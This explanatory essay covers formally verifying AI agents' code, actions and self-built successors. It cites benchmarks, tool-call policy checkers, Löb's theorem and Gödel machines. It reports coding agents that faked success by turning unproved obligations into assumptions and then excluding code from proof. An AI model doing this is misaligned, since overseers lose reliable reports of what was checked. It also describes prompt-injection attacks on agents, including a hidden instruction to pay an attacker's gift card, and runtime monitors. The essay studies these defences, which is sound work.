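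OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and run to about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In one case, it went beyond proving the absence of crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard.

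In some cases Claude had to patch a library before it could prove anything, because the original claim was false. The theorem then applies to the patched version, not to the copies already installed on people's computers. This pattern is encouraging for agents, because the failed proof led to the fault and a small change made the program both better and provable. An agent that can't prove its case for one action could likewise try to repair the action.

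### What 49,280 proof obligations missed

Security software has to do more than avoid crashes, and a project in Germany shows how much of the rest a proof can leave out. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes how AI agents built a collection of cryptographic and network software under his supervision. They used GPT-5.5 at first and then mostly Claude Opus 4.8. The code is in SPARK, a part of the Ada language designed for verification, and comes to 77,700 lines. A tool called GNATprove generated 49,280 proof obligations, or verification conditions, and the collection has a proof for every one. (A person wrote one component, a hash map with 1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations.)

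Philipp wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. For the first three components, he spent about 16 hours on supervision and €150 on model usage. Conventional solvers handled nearly all the proof obligations. The agent used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the two that the solvers could not, including one about rearranging an 8 × 8 grid of bits.

The obligations vary in what they establish. GNATprove showed that a few components, such as the SHA hash functions and AES encryption, compute the right function. For the post-quantum encryption schemes and the network protocols, it mostly showed only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. Both functional defects that Philipp describes were in this second group.

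The first error was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. One step packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest size and wrong for the larger ones. The code never crashed, so it met every obligation. It also passed the official test examples for the smallest size, but those for the larger sizes exposed the error. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But his table shows that the FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors, so it may be more accurate to say that nobody had specified what this step should compute.

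The second defect was in SSH, the protocol people use to log in to remote computers. Both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The standard and the agent's code differed in the order of two of them:

standard: HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ session id)

agent's code: HASH(*K* ‖ *X* ‖ *H* ‖ session id)

Here *K* is the shared secret, *H* is a hash of the opening exchange, *X* is a letter identifying the key to derive, and ‖ joins the items end to end. Both versions are free of run-time errors. The opening handshake still succeeded, because it depends on *H* but not on the derived keys. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had tested the program only against another copy of the same program, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would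 have worked.

A functional specification describes only a program's output, so a program proved to meet one can still leak a secret key through the time it takes to run. Philipp's agents had to use testing tools to check for such leaks. The proofs also apply to the source code, so a compiler bug could make the compiled program violate its specification. Anthropic and Theorem avoided that risk by proving their claims about compiled code.

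The agents also cheated. In an early version of one component, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it marked them as assumptions and reported success. Philipp noticed and added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then cheated in another way, by excluding code from the proof in many places. He couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as networking code, has to be outside the proof. An agent that acts only on proof could block the first trick with an axiom check like Comparator's. Blocking the second would require its designers to specify in advance which code the proof must cover.

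### Writing the right specification

In 2025, models were much worse at writing proofs than specifications. Ye and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, the best general model they tested, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of VERINA's tasks and a working proof for only 4.9%. The success rate for proofs has since reached 99.5%. Progress on specifications is harder to measure because they have to be compared with something.

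*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) studied this problem with CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks in Lean. For each task, a system reads a description in ordinary language and writes a specification. It passes only if it also proves that its specification is equivalent to one written by a person. Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 67 tasks over three rounds of attempts.

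Errors in the benchmark caused most of the failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted all of these findings. Claude produced at least one valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 for 93.2% and Kimi K2.5 for 87.0%. The models judged validity themselves, but Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its judgements reliable. On short, clearly described tasks, these models seem to write better specifications than the people who built the benchmark.

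Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 had mistakes in how they expressed the idea in Lean. Another 21 faults came from misreading the description. The most common Lean mistake was writing "and" where the meaning required "if … then". For the maximum of a list, the correct clause is "for every number *x*, if *x* is in the list, then *x* ≤ *m*". With "and", it becomes "for every number *x*, *x* is in the list and *x* ≤ *m*". No list contains every number, so no program can satisfy it.

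Trying to prove a program correct is an unreliable way to find mistakes in its specification, and it exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the models wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification, especially when the fault made the specification weaker. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more faults. However, this method misses the faults when no program can satisfy either specification, because two such specifications count as equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

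In another 13 tasks, the human specification was sound, but the description had other reasonable readings. The readings differed mostly on unusual inputs. For the maximum of a list, one author might exclude the empty list and another might require the answer 0. When Sosso and colleagues had Claude write out all the reasonable readings of 105 tasks, it produced 290 specifications, and only 15 matched the human version. The models could write precise specifications but couldn't identify the one the author intended.

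Two CLEVER tasks have a different problem, which is that they involve unsolved questions in number theory. One is about the Collatz sequence and the other is about prime Fibonacci numbers. The obvious program for the second goes through the Fibonacci numbers until it finds as many primes as the user requested. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers, so nobody can prove that the program always stops. It works for every request anyone is likely to make, but an agent that needed a proof before running a program couldn't use it.

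Steinhardt suggests choosing a program that is easy to reason about, which would help here. The program could stop after a fixed number of steps and report that it had found no answer, which would make it easy to prove that it stops. But it would no longer meet the original specification, so somebody would have to decide that "no answer" is acceptable.

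## Proving that an action beats the default

A proof that a program meets its specification shows that the program's results are acceptable. A target theorem is a comparison, because it states that an action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback action. To state and prove one, an agent needs:

1. a model of the world, which gives the probability of each outcome after each action
2. a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number
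3. a proof of the inequality between the two averages.

A theorem prover supplies only the proof. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the function EU combines the model with the utility function, so how people define EU determines whether the inequality is true.

### One uncertain probability

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An action yields utility 1 with probability *p* and 0.2 otherwise, while the fallback action always yields 0.8. The action's expected utility is

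*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

This is at least 0.8 exactly when *p* is at least 0.75. In Lean, half of that claim is:

```
example (p : ℚ) (hp : p ≥ 3/4) : p * 1 + (1 - p) * (1/5) ≥ 4/5 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic `linarith`, a conventional program for linear inequalities, finds the whole proof. If the agent knows that *p* is 0.9, the action is worth 0.92 and the proof is trivial.

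Now suppose the agent knows only that *p* lies between 0.7 and 0.95. The claim that the action is at least as good as the fallback for every *p* in this range is false, because at *p* = 0.7 the action is worth only 0.76. A better prover would only find this counterexample sooner. The true *p* may still be 0.9, in which case the agent gives up a gain of 0.12 by choosing the fallback.

The agent could assign probabilities to the possible values of *p*. Fallenstein and Soares allow for this, since their agent may have a probability distribution over environments. If all values in the range are equally likely, the average *p* is 0.825, the action's expected utility is 0.86, and the target theorem is true and easy to prove. But the proof doesn't justify the assumption that the values are equally likely. If *p* is really 0.7, the agent takes a bad action on the basis of a valid proof.

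Changing the action may be safer. If a backup plan raised the utility of the bad outcome from 0.2 to one third, the action would be at least as good as the fallback for every *p* in the range. Steinhardt had this kind of substitution in mind when he suggested choosing options that are easy to reason about.

The agent could also find out more before it acts. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) simulates agents whose memories may be out of date or tampered with. For example, an agent might remember that a folder holds only temporary files when other people have since started using it. The agent keeps a list of possible "worlds" and acts only if the action is safe in all of them. In the main experiment, a calibration step kept the true world on the list at least 95% of the time.

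| Rule for acting | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Require safety in every listed world | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| The same, with up to two checks first | 2.6% | 97.4% |

A check might look up who owns the folder. Without checks, the strict rule made the agent fall back in more than half of the cases. A single well-chosen check raised the completion rate to 95.1%, so most of the loss came from missing information that the agent could easily get. Real agents will find this harder, because the simulation had only three to six worlds per case and its checks always gave the right answer. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world off the initial list 10% of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. Checks can't fix this, since they only help the agent choose among the worlds on its list.

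### From proof rates to lost value

Even when the target theorems are true, the prover may fail to prove some of them. The value the agent loses depends on which actions it fails to justify. Suppose ten candidate actions are better than the fallback by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The prover finds a proof for each with probability *r*, independently of the others, and the agent takes the best action for which it has a proof.

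The agent gains at least *k* unless the prover fails on all 11 − *k* candidates worth *k* or more, so the probability of gaining at least *k* is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(11 − *k*). Adding these probabilities for *k* from 1 to 10 gives the average:

expected gain = 10 − [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … + (1 − *r*)¹⁰]

The table uses four sample proof rates, since nobody knows the rate for target theorems. The first three, 9%, 30% and 44%, are the shares of OEIS conjectures that three AI systems settled. The fourth, 99%, is close to EUREKA's proof rate on short programs. The last two columns drop the assumption that every candidate has the same independent chance.

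| Proof rate *r* | Expected gain, independent proofs | Best three actions unprovable | All ten proofs succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 44% | 8.7 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 9.99 | 6.99 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | 10 |

If each proof succeeds or fails independently, an agent with a proof rate of 30% fails to justify 70% of the better actions but loses only 23% of the available value. This supports Steinhardt's view that an agent loses little value by requiring a proof. But if the best three actions are unprovable, even an agent that can justify all the other better actions gains only 7. If all the proofs depend on the same hard lemma about the environment, a proof rate of 30% yields a gain of only 3, because having several candidates no longer helps.

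Nobody has measured how an action's value relates to its chance of having a proof, so we don't know which column is most realistic. It may be the third, if the most valuable actions are ambitious ones whose effects the model describes poorly. Candidates for the same decision also share a model and a fallback, so their proofs probably succeed or fail together more often than they would by chance. But an agent that can invent new candidates isn't limited to ten, and it can design them to be easy to prove.

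### Tool calls that must pass a formal check

Existing agents face simpler requirements. In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), a talk about AI in business, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer proposed treating agents as guilty until proven innocent. Under his scheme, an agent writes its entire plan as a program before acting. A solver checks the plan against the company's rules, and the plan runs only if it passes.

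Meijer's example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. In his scheme, the plan defines a table of possible deals, each with a customer, a model and a price. The rules define a table of permitted deals, none below a floor price. The solver searches for a deal in the plan's table that is not in the permitted one. If it finds none, the plan obeys the rules.

Meijer prefers this simple logic to Lean because a solver can handle it automatically. In another talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (2026), he outlined a design that uses Lean and Dafny, an automated program verifier. Agents in this design submit safety proofs with their plans. He thinks refusing a plan does almost no harm, since the agent can generate another. That is true only if some plan both obeys the rules and meets the user's needs. If the rules leave out a legitimate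 action that the user needs, generating more plans won't help.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells a check on individual tool calls. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the product in March. Every request from an agent to a tool goes through a gateway, which checks it against policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules, and blocks it unless a policy allows it. AWS also uses automated reasoning to check the policies themselves and, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, flags any that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

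Several research groups have measured how such checks affect what agents get done. Most used τ²-bench, in which an agent must follow a written policy while serving simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the τ²-bench policies in Lean as 45 rules covering 43 tools. Before each tool call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the company's database and evaluates the rules. It allows the call only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no needed information is missing. In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.

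Sankar and colleagues proved once, in advance, that LeanGuard allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal policy, so neither the agent nor LeanGuard constructs a proof for each call. Checking a call is an ordinary calculation, which is much easier than proving a new theorem.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Meijer's proposal. The agent writes a plan with branches, and Dafny tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules and never gets stuck. Suppose a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. If the policy also requires the agent to check that no flight has departed, Dafny rejects the plan because one path skips this check. The agent then gets up to eight more tries. A separate monitor checks each call as it happens, since the agent may deviate from its plan or may have failed to produce a fully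 verified one.

Two other groups used checks that need no theorem prover while the agent works. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short checks by hand for the airline tasks. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model extract rules from written policies, then used a program to find rules that could not work. They tested their system on τ²-bench and on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

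| Study | Agent and tasks | Completed without the check | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | five Qwen models, τ²-bench, refusals without reasons | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues | the same, refusals with reasons | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues | the same models, harmless tasks in DTap, no permission to write | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, τ²-bench airline | 64.0% | 88.0% |
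| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, τ²-bench retail | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 18.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, τ²-bench airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2, τ²-bench airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, AgentDojo banking, no attacks | 79.2% | 70.8% |

DTap is another benchmark for attacks on agents, and Toolathlon consists of long tasks, which here involve files, documents and a command line. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 without the check include tasks that it completed while breaking a rule. If those tasks count as failures, its rates are 52.0%, 46.5% and 11.6%.

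A check can increase the number of completed tasks because a forbidden action often ruins the task. The airline tools in τ²-bench will cancel a ticket even if the policy forbids it. Of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with GPT-4o mini, 78% left the database wrong without any error message. A refusal prevents the damage and lets the agent try something else. GPT-4o mini showed the gain again in a repeat with three times as many runs. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the four checks, which blocked ineligible cancellations and was right all 161 times it intervened. Another check was right only 5% of the time.

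Soteria (He et al.) also shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan as it works, and this guidance probably produced most of the system's large gains. On the retail tasks, unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in only about 12% of cases, so preventing violations can't account for a rise of 37 percentage points. In a test of the separate parts on the airline tasks, verifying the plans raised rule-abiding success by two points for GPT-5.4 mini and not at all for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor later in the test raised it by 10 and 24 points, respectively.

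In Soteria's experiments, when GPT-5.4 mini had to write each plan from scratch, 38 of 60 (63%) passed every check within the retry limit. When the same model could build plans from a library of standard procedures with existing proofs, 65 of 68 (96%) passed the same verifier. This is direct evidence for Steinhardt's point, since the agent improved its chances by choosing plans that were easy to verify.

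Sankar and colleagues tried to make refused calls acceptable. For 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, Lean searched for a small change that would satisfy the policy and still fit the user's request. For example, if an account has $40 left in its budget, Lean might reduce a proposed $70 payment to $40, provided the task allows it. Lean found a change and proved it acceptable in 88 cases, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the experiment doesn't show how many more tasks they would have completed.

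### When the rules are wrong

The largest loss in the table came from the policy itself. In the DTap test, agents had permission to read data but not to change anything, so LeanGuard blocked harmless changes along with harmful ones. The phone-company tasks rarely require changes, and agents completed about 75% of the harmless ones with or without the check. With the check, the success rate of direct attacks on these tasks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

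Rules that a language model extracts can fail in less obvious ways. Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop could not work as written. One turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool until authentication, including the tools the agent needed to authenticate users. Another rule, from their development work, looked sound but blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs that had completed the task. These are incomplete specifications in the VERINA benchmark's sense, and each would widen an agent's provability gap even if proof search never failed.

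### Obeying a rule and doing good

These systems prove or check that an action breaks no rule, but none proves that the action is better than doing nothing. Doing nothing usually breaks no rule either. In Meijer's scheme, a chatbot that never sells a car has an empty table of deals, which is a subset of any table of permitted deals. Likewise, an agent that never cancels a reservation satisfies the rule that it must check for departed flights before every cancellation.

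In Soteria's results on Toolathlon, all four models obeyed every formal rule on every task but completed only 9.3% to 18.6% of the tasks. Dafny's proof that a plan never gets stuck doesn't guarantee that the task gets done either, because an agent can reach the end of its plan without doing what the user wanted.

An action can also do harm while obeying every rule. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, attackers tried to make the agent send money to their accounts. Yu and colleagues' rules allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. The rules stopped every payment to an attacker, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to someone the user had paid before. The rules permitted those payments, though each was clearly worse than no payment. They also blocked a legitimate payment when the recipient's account number appeared only in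 the bill. A sound target theorem would have to allow the legitimate payment and rule out the harmful ones.

To prove such theorems, the agent would need a utility function that includes what the user wants. τ²-bench contains something close to this, because it specifies what the database should contain at the end of each task. An agent with that information could assign utility 1 to the correct database and 0 to any other, and many target theorems would be easy to prove. A real agent has to infer what the user wants from a conversation, and better theorem proving doesn't help with that.

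A rule is easier to write because it doesn't require anyone to rank all possible outcomes. He and colleagues needed only a few hours per benchmark to write and check their rules, though they also corrected errors and added missing rules while auditing the results.

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

In the 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues argued for extending formal guarantees to much more powerful AI. They proposed three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. The specification could be a target theorem or a weaker requirement, such as a limit on the probability of a disaster.

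Proof is attractive because it covers every situation in the model, while a test covers only the situations somebody tried. People can also examine the model and the specification without understanding how the AI works. If the AI later behaves unexpectedly but within the model, the proof still applies.

The main objection is that nobody has an adequate model of an open environment such as a city or a financial market. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a forum post defending the approach, identifies Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive critiques.

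The comments on the post focus on sound overapproximations, models that include everything the real system can do and possibly more. Steinhardt's diagram with extra arrows was an example. One commenter asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, which a capable AI might learn to exploit. Another called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

In the earlier example, a range from 0 to 1 is certain to contain the true value of *p* but is too wide to prove anything useful, while a range from 0.8 to 0.9 is narrow enough for the proof but might leave out the true value. Measurements can provide a range that is both narrow and reliable for a machine that runs the same operation thousands of times, but perhaps nothing can provide one for people's reactions to something new.

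Defenders of the approach reply that it doesn't require certainty. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, pointed out that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is a quantifiable failure rate, not necessarily zero. This corrects an exaggerated picture of the proposal but doesn't answer the objection about models, because the probabilities, like *p*, have to come from a model.

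Akewar and Ranjan make a more promising argument, that an agent needs to model only the facts that could change whether its action is safe. Before it deletes a file, it matters who owns the file and whether anyone can restore it, but the contents of unrelated files don't matter. Similarly, the target theorem in the first example only requires the agent to show that *p* is at least 0.75. But the agent still has to know which facts matter. An expert could probably list most of them for a company's file system, but in an open environment the dangerous fact may be one that nobody thought to include. In the simulation with missing worlds, such omissions led directly to unsafe actions.

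Monitoring an AI while it runs can catch some of these errors. It is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. The commenter who called the models risible liked the idea of monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. Soteria does a limited form of monitoring. It compares each tool's result with the result expected under the model, and stops the agent if they differ. The check comes after the call, so it can't prevent irreversible damage from that call.

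AI could also learn the world model from data, but a learned model can predict well in general and still be wrong about the action that matters. A survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since mistakes can also enter through the agent's observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly notes that a plausible prediction of what a robot will see next may lack the physical and causal detail that a safe decision requires. Strong guarantees also remain difficult when conditions differ from those in training.

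Dalrymple's research programme has since changed direction. He launched Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said the programme had abandoned the selection process for one of its technical areas and expanded its work on tools. The programme had aimed to provide assurance for the control of physical systems, but it would now build general tools for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme will apply these tools to cybersecurity and that Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes fleets of AI agents that produce formally verified work at unprecedented speed.

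ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and doesn't concede the critics' point about world models, but the change does move the effort to an area where good models already exist. One commenter who doubted much of the original plan made an exception for software security. A processor follows its published instruction set far more closely than a city follows any set of equations, so a proof about a program is much more likely to hold when the program runs.

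## Proving that a successor is safe to build

Building a successor that will make its own decisions is the hardest action for an agent to justify, even though the successor is a program and AI provers are good at proving things about programs. An agent builds a more capable successor because the successor will find actions that the agent can't, so the agent can't list those actions in advance and prove each of them good. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this problem the Vingean principle, a name it takes from a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A theory of trust between agents has to allow for successors whose choices nobody can predict, so trust has to rest on their general properties.

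The obvious property to require of the successor is that it also acts only on proof. This case worried Fallenstein in her exchange with Steinhardt.

### What the agent has to prove

Fallenstein and Soares worked out what such an argument needs. In outline, it goes:

1. The successor's default policy is on average at least as good as the agent's own fallback action.
2. After any observation, the successor either takes its default action or has a valid proof that some other action is at least as good.
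3. Whatever the successor proves is true.
4. So the successor always does at least as well as its default, and building it is at least as good as the fallback action.

Suppose the agent's fallback action is worth 0.5. The successor will make one of two equally likely observations, and its default is worth 0.5 after one and 0.6 after the other, an average of 0.55. If the successor never does worse than its default, building it is worth at least 0.55, whatever it chooses.

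The first two claims are familiar kinds of claim. One compares two simple default policies, and the other follows from the successor's source code. The third is a claim about logic, which people who believe the axioms of set theory accept without much thought and rely on when they trust the original agent. But the agent must prove it in its own theory T.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □φ means "T proves φ". If the successor also uses T, the agent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every claim φ of the form "this action is at least as good as the default". Löb's theorem (1955) states that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ.

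The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Suppose T proved L. T can check its own proofs, so it would also prove □L. L says that φ follows from □L, so T would prove φ.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is just what L says, so T has proved L.
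6. T therefore proves □L, and by step 4 it proves φ.

Let φ be the claim that some terrible action is at least as good as the successor's default. If T proves that any such claim is true whenever T can prove it, then by Löb's theorem T proves φ. The same argument applies to every other action, so T proves that no action is worse than the default, and an agent using T would accept any of them.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T is consistent.

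An agent that uses ZFC can't use this argument to justify a successor that also uses ZFC, even if the successor is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. Stronger proof search does not remove it, because if ZFC is consistent, no general proof of its reliability exists within ZFC. The agent can still justify a successor simple enough for it to work out what the successor will do, but then it doesn't need to trust the successor's proofs.

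The obstacle also protects the agent from a mistake. Imagine an agent whose only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again. If it trusts its later self completely, it can reason that the later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using ZFC can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button.

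Agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs don't run into Löb's theorem in the same form, but that doesn't give them a good reason to trust their successors. Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system that falls into almost the same procrastination paradox. Demski and colleagues prove that certain expected-utility maximizers never strictly prefer to modify themselves. In the simplest result, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, so no version of it has to trust another. In the next, they assume that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself, and they concede that the result relies too heavily on this assumption.

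### Seven theories for seven rewrites

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes axioms stating that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can build one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses ZFC, and it can't justify an eighth in this way.

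Designers could instead start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, since a million rewrites might be enough in practice. All these theories are consistent if ZFC together with a strongly inaccessible cardinal is consistent. Such a cardinal is an infinite number so large that the sets below it form a model of set theory. Fallenstein and Soares still found the chain unsatisfying because every improvement to the agent weakens its logic.

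Their 2014 paper describes a more promising partial solution, based on an earlier result of Fallenstein's. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory trusts the *next* one, so the agent never runs out of theories. The trust covers only claims that something holds at every time step, where a computer can check each step. If the environment is computable, "the AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*", for every *t*, is such a claim.

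A comparison of expected utilities may involve an infinite future, but Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it in this form. They give each time step a utility between 0 and 1 and weight later steps less, so that the weights have a finite sum. The action's total utility is at least the fallback's if, for every pair of cut-off times, the action's utility up to the first cut-off plus the most utility it could gain afterwards is at least the fallback's utility up to the second. Each comparison is a finite calculation, as long as the utilities and weights are computable fractions. Fallenstein and Soares still regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

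### Keeping the gate fixed

Some replacements avoid the problem altogether. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install updates to itself. It could require a proof that each update is safe until the next one is installed, and also check that the update leaves the proof checker and the installation procedure unchanged. People then have to establish only once, from outside the system, that the checker is sound, and the system never has to prove this about itself.

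The Milawa prover can replace its own proof checker with a new version if it is given a proof that the new version accepts only statements that were already provable. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* suggests compilers as a test case for safe self-improvement. A compiler can compile its own next version, and every version must meet the same requirement, that compiled programs keep their meaning.

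This approach suits rules better than comparisons. An agent that must never overwrite a file does no harm if each version hands its work to the next forever. But if the agent with the button may always build a successor with the same gate, it can put off pressing the button forever without breaking the rule. A fixed gate also rules out any successor that needs a stronger logic. These two limitations may matter little for a system whose designers mainly want it to avoid certain kinds of damage.

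### The attempt in Botworld

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then at Cambridge, wanted to allow more general replacements, in which the successor may have a different gate. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, the Future of Life Institute's page for a $36,750 grant to Kumar, describes the plan. Several partial solutions had been worked out on paper but were hard to implement in existing proof software, so the project would build a toy agent that used them.

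The setting was Botworld, a simulated grid on which programs control robots that can inspect, build and destroy one another. *Exploring Botworld* explains that the designers wanted concrete games for studying how a given agent handles a given situation.

The method, called model polymorphism, replaces the fixed number seven with a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar write Safe(*t*, *v*) for the claim that system *v*, along with any updates it permits, behaves safely for *t* updates. Before installing *v*, the current system demands a proof of this:

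for every *t*, if there are *t* nested large cardinals, then Safe(*t*, *v*)

Because of Löb's theorem, the current system can't simply conclude that Safe(*t*, *v*) holds, but it can if there are *t* + 1 nested cardinals. Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal, but installing *v* uses up one update, so the number of cardinals needed still matches the number of updates left. Every generation can therefore require a proof of the same form, and none has a weaker logic than its parent. This requires assuming at the start that *t* nested cardinals exist for every *t*. That assumption follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinite number, which set theorists often assume.

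By 2015, Kumar's team had automated the central step in the proof assistant HOL4 with about 1,800 lines of code. In 2017 they estimated that building the agent itself would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 person-years for the prerequisites, and they listed missing specifications among the needs. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports Kumar's view that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and learned what a prototype would require.

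Nobody seems to have rerun the project with the provers of 2026, so any estimate of the effort it would take now is an inference. AI would probably save the most time in writing the proofs. Gauss finished the sphere packing proof in five days, when the human team had expected to need six months. If, hypothetically, three of the project's four person-years were proof writing, and AI made that part twenty times faster, the total would fall to a little over one person-year. The prerequisites would also take less work, partly because people can reuse what already exists and partly because AI can now verify substantial software.

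Machine-learning provers would probably reduce the work of writing specifications least. A model could draft a formal description of Botworld and its robots, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as safe there and check that the formal version matches that decision. Assuming large cardinals takes no work, and no prover can remove the need for an assumption of that sort.

One developer's undated repository, emberian's *svenvs*, gives some support to this division. It presents a system in which an untrusted program can change its own policy, and even the proof checker, only by supplying a proof. The repository lists machine-checked proofs that such changes are safe when they make the checker faster or more efficient. It assumes the step in which a checker approves a successor with a stronger logic. The developer believes this step could be proved from Fallenstein and Kumar's large-cardinal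 definitions and attributes the missing proof to a shortage of computing power and memory. The developer has also proved that live replacement of the checker is safe, but has never run it.

### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is an improvement is older than MIRI's work. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for computing time. It continues until it finds a new program and a proof that switching to it now yields more utility than keeping the current code.

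"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search, so it also includes any better rewrite the search might find later. An accepted rewrite is therefore the best available relative to the axioms, and the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This also makes the proof very demanding, because it has to cover everything the current program might do in future.

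Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove. This didn't trouble him. He argued that if no such proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people improve software all the time without proofs, by trying changes and keeping what works.

Fallenstein and Soares found a more specific difficulty. A Gödel machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" anything, and it might by luck approve the best possible action, which no rewrite could beat.

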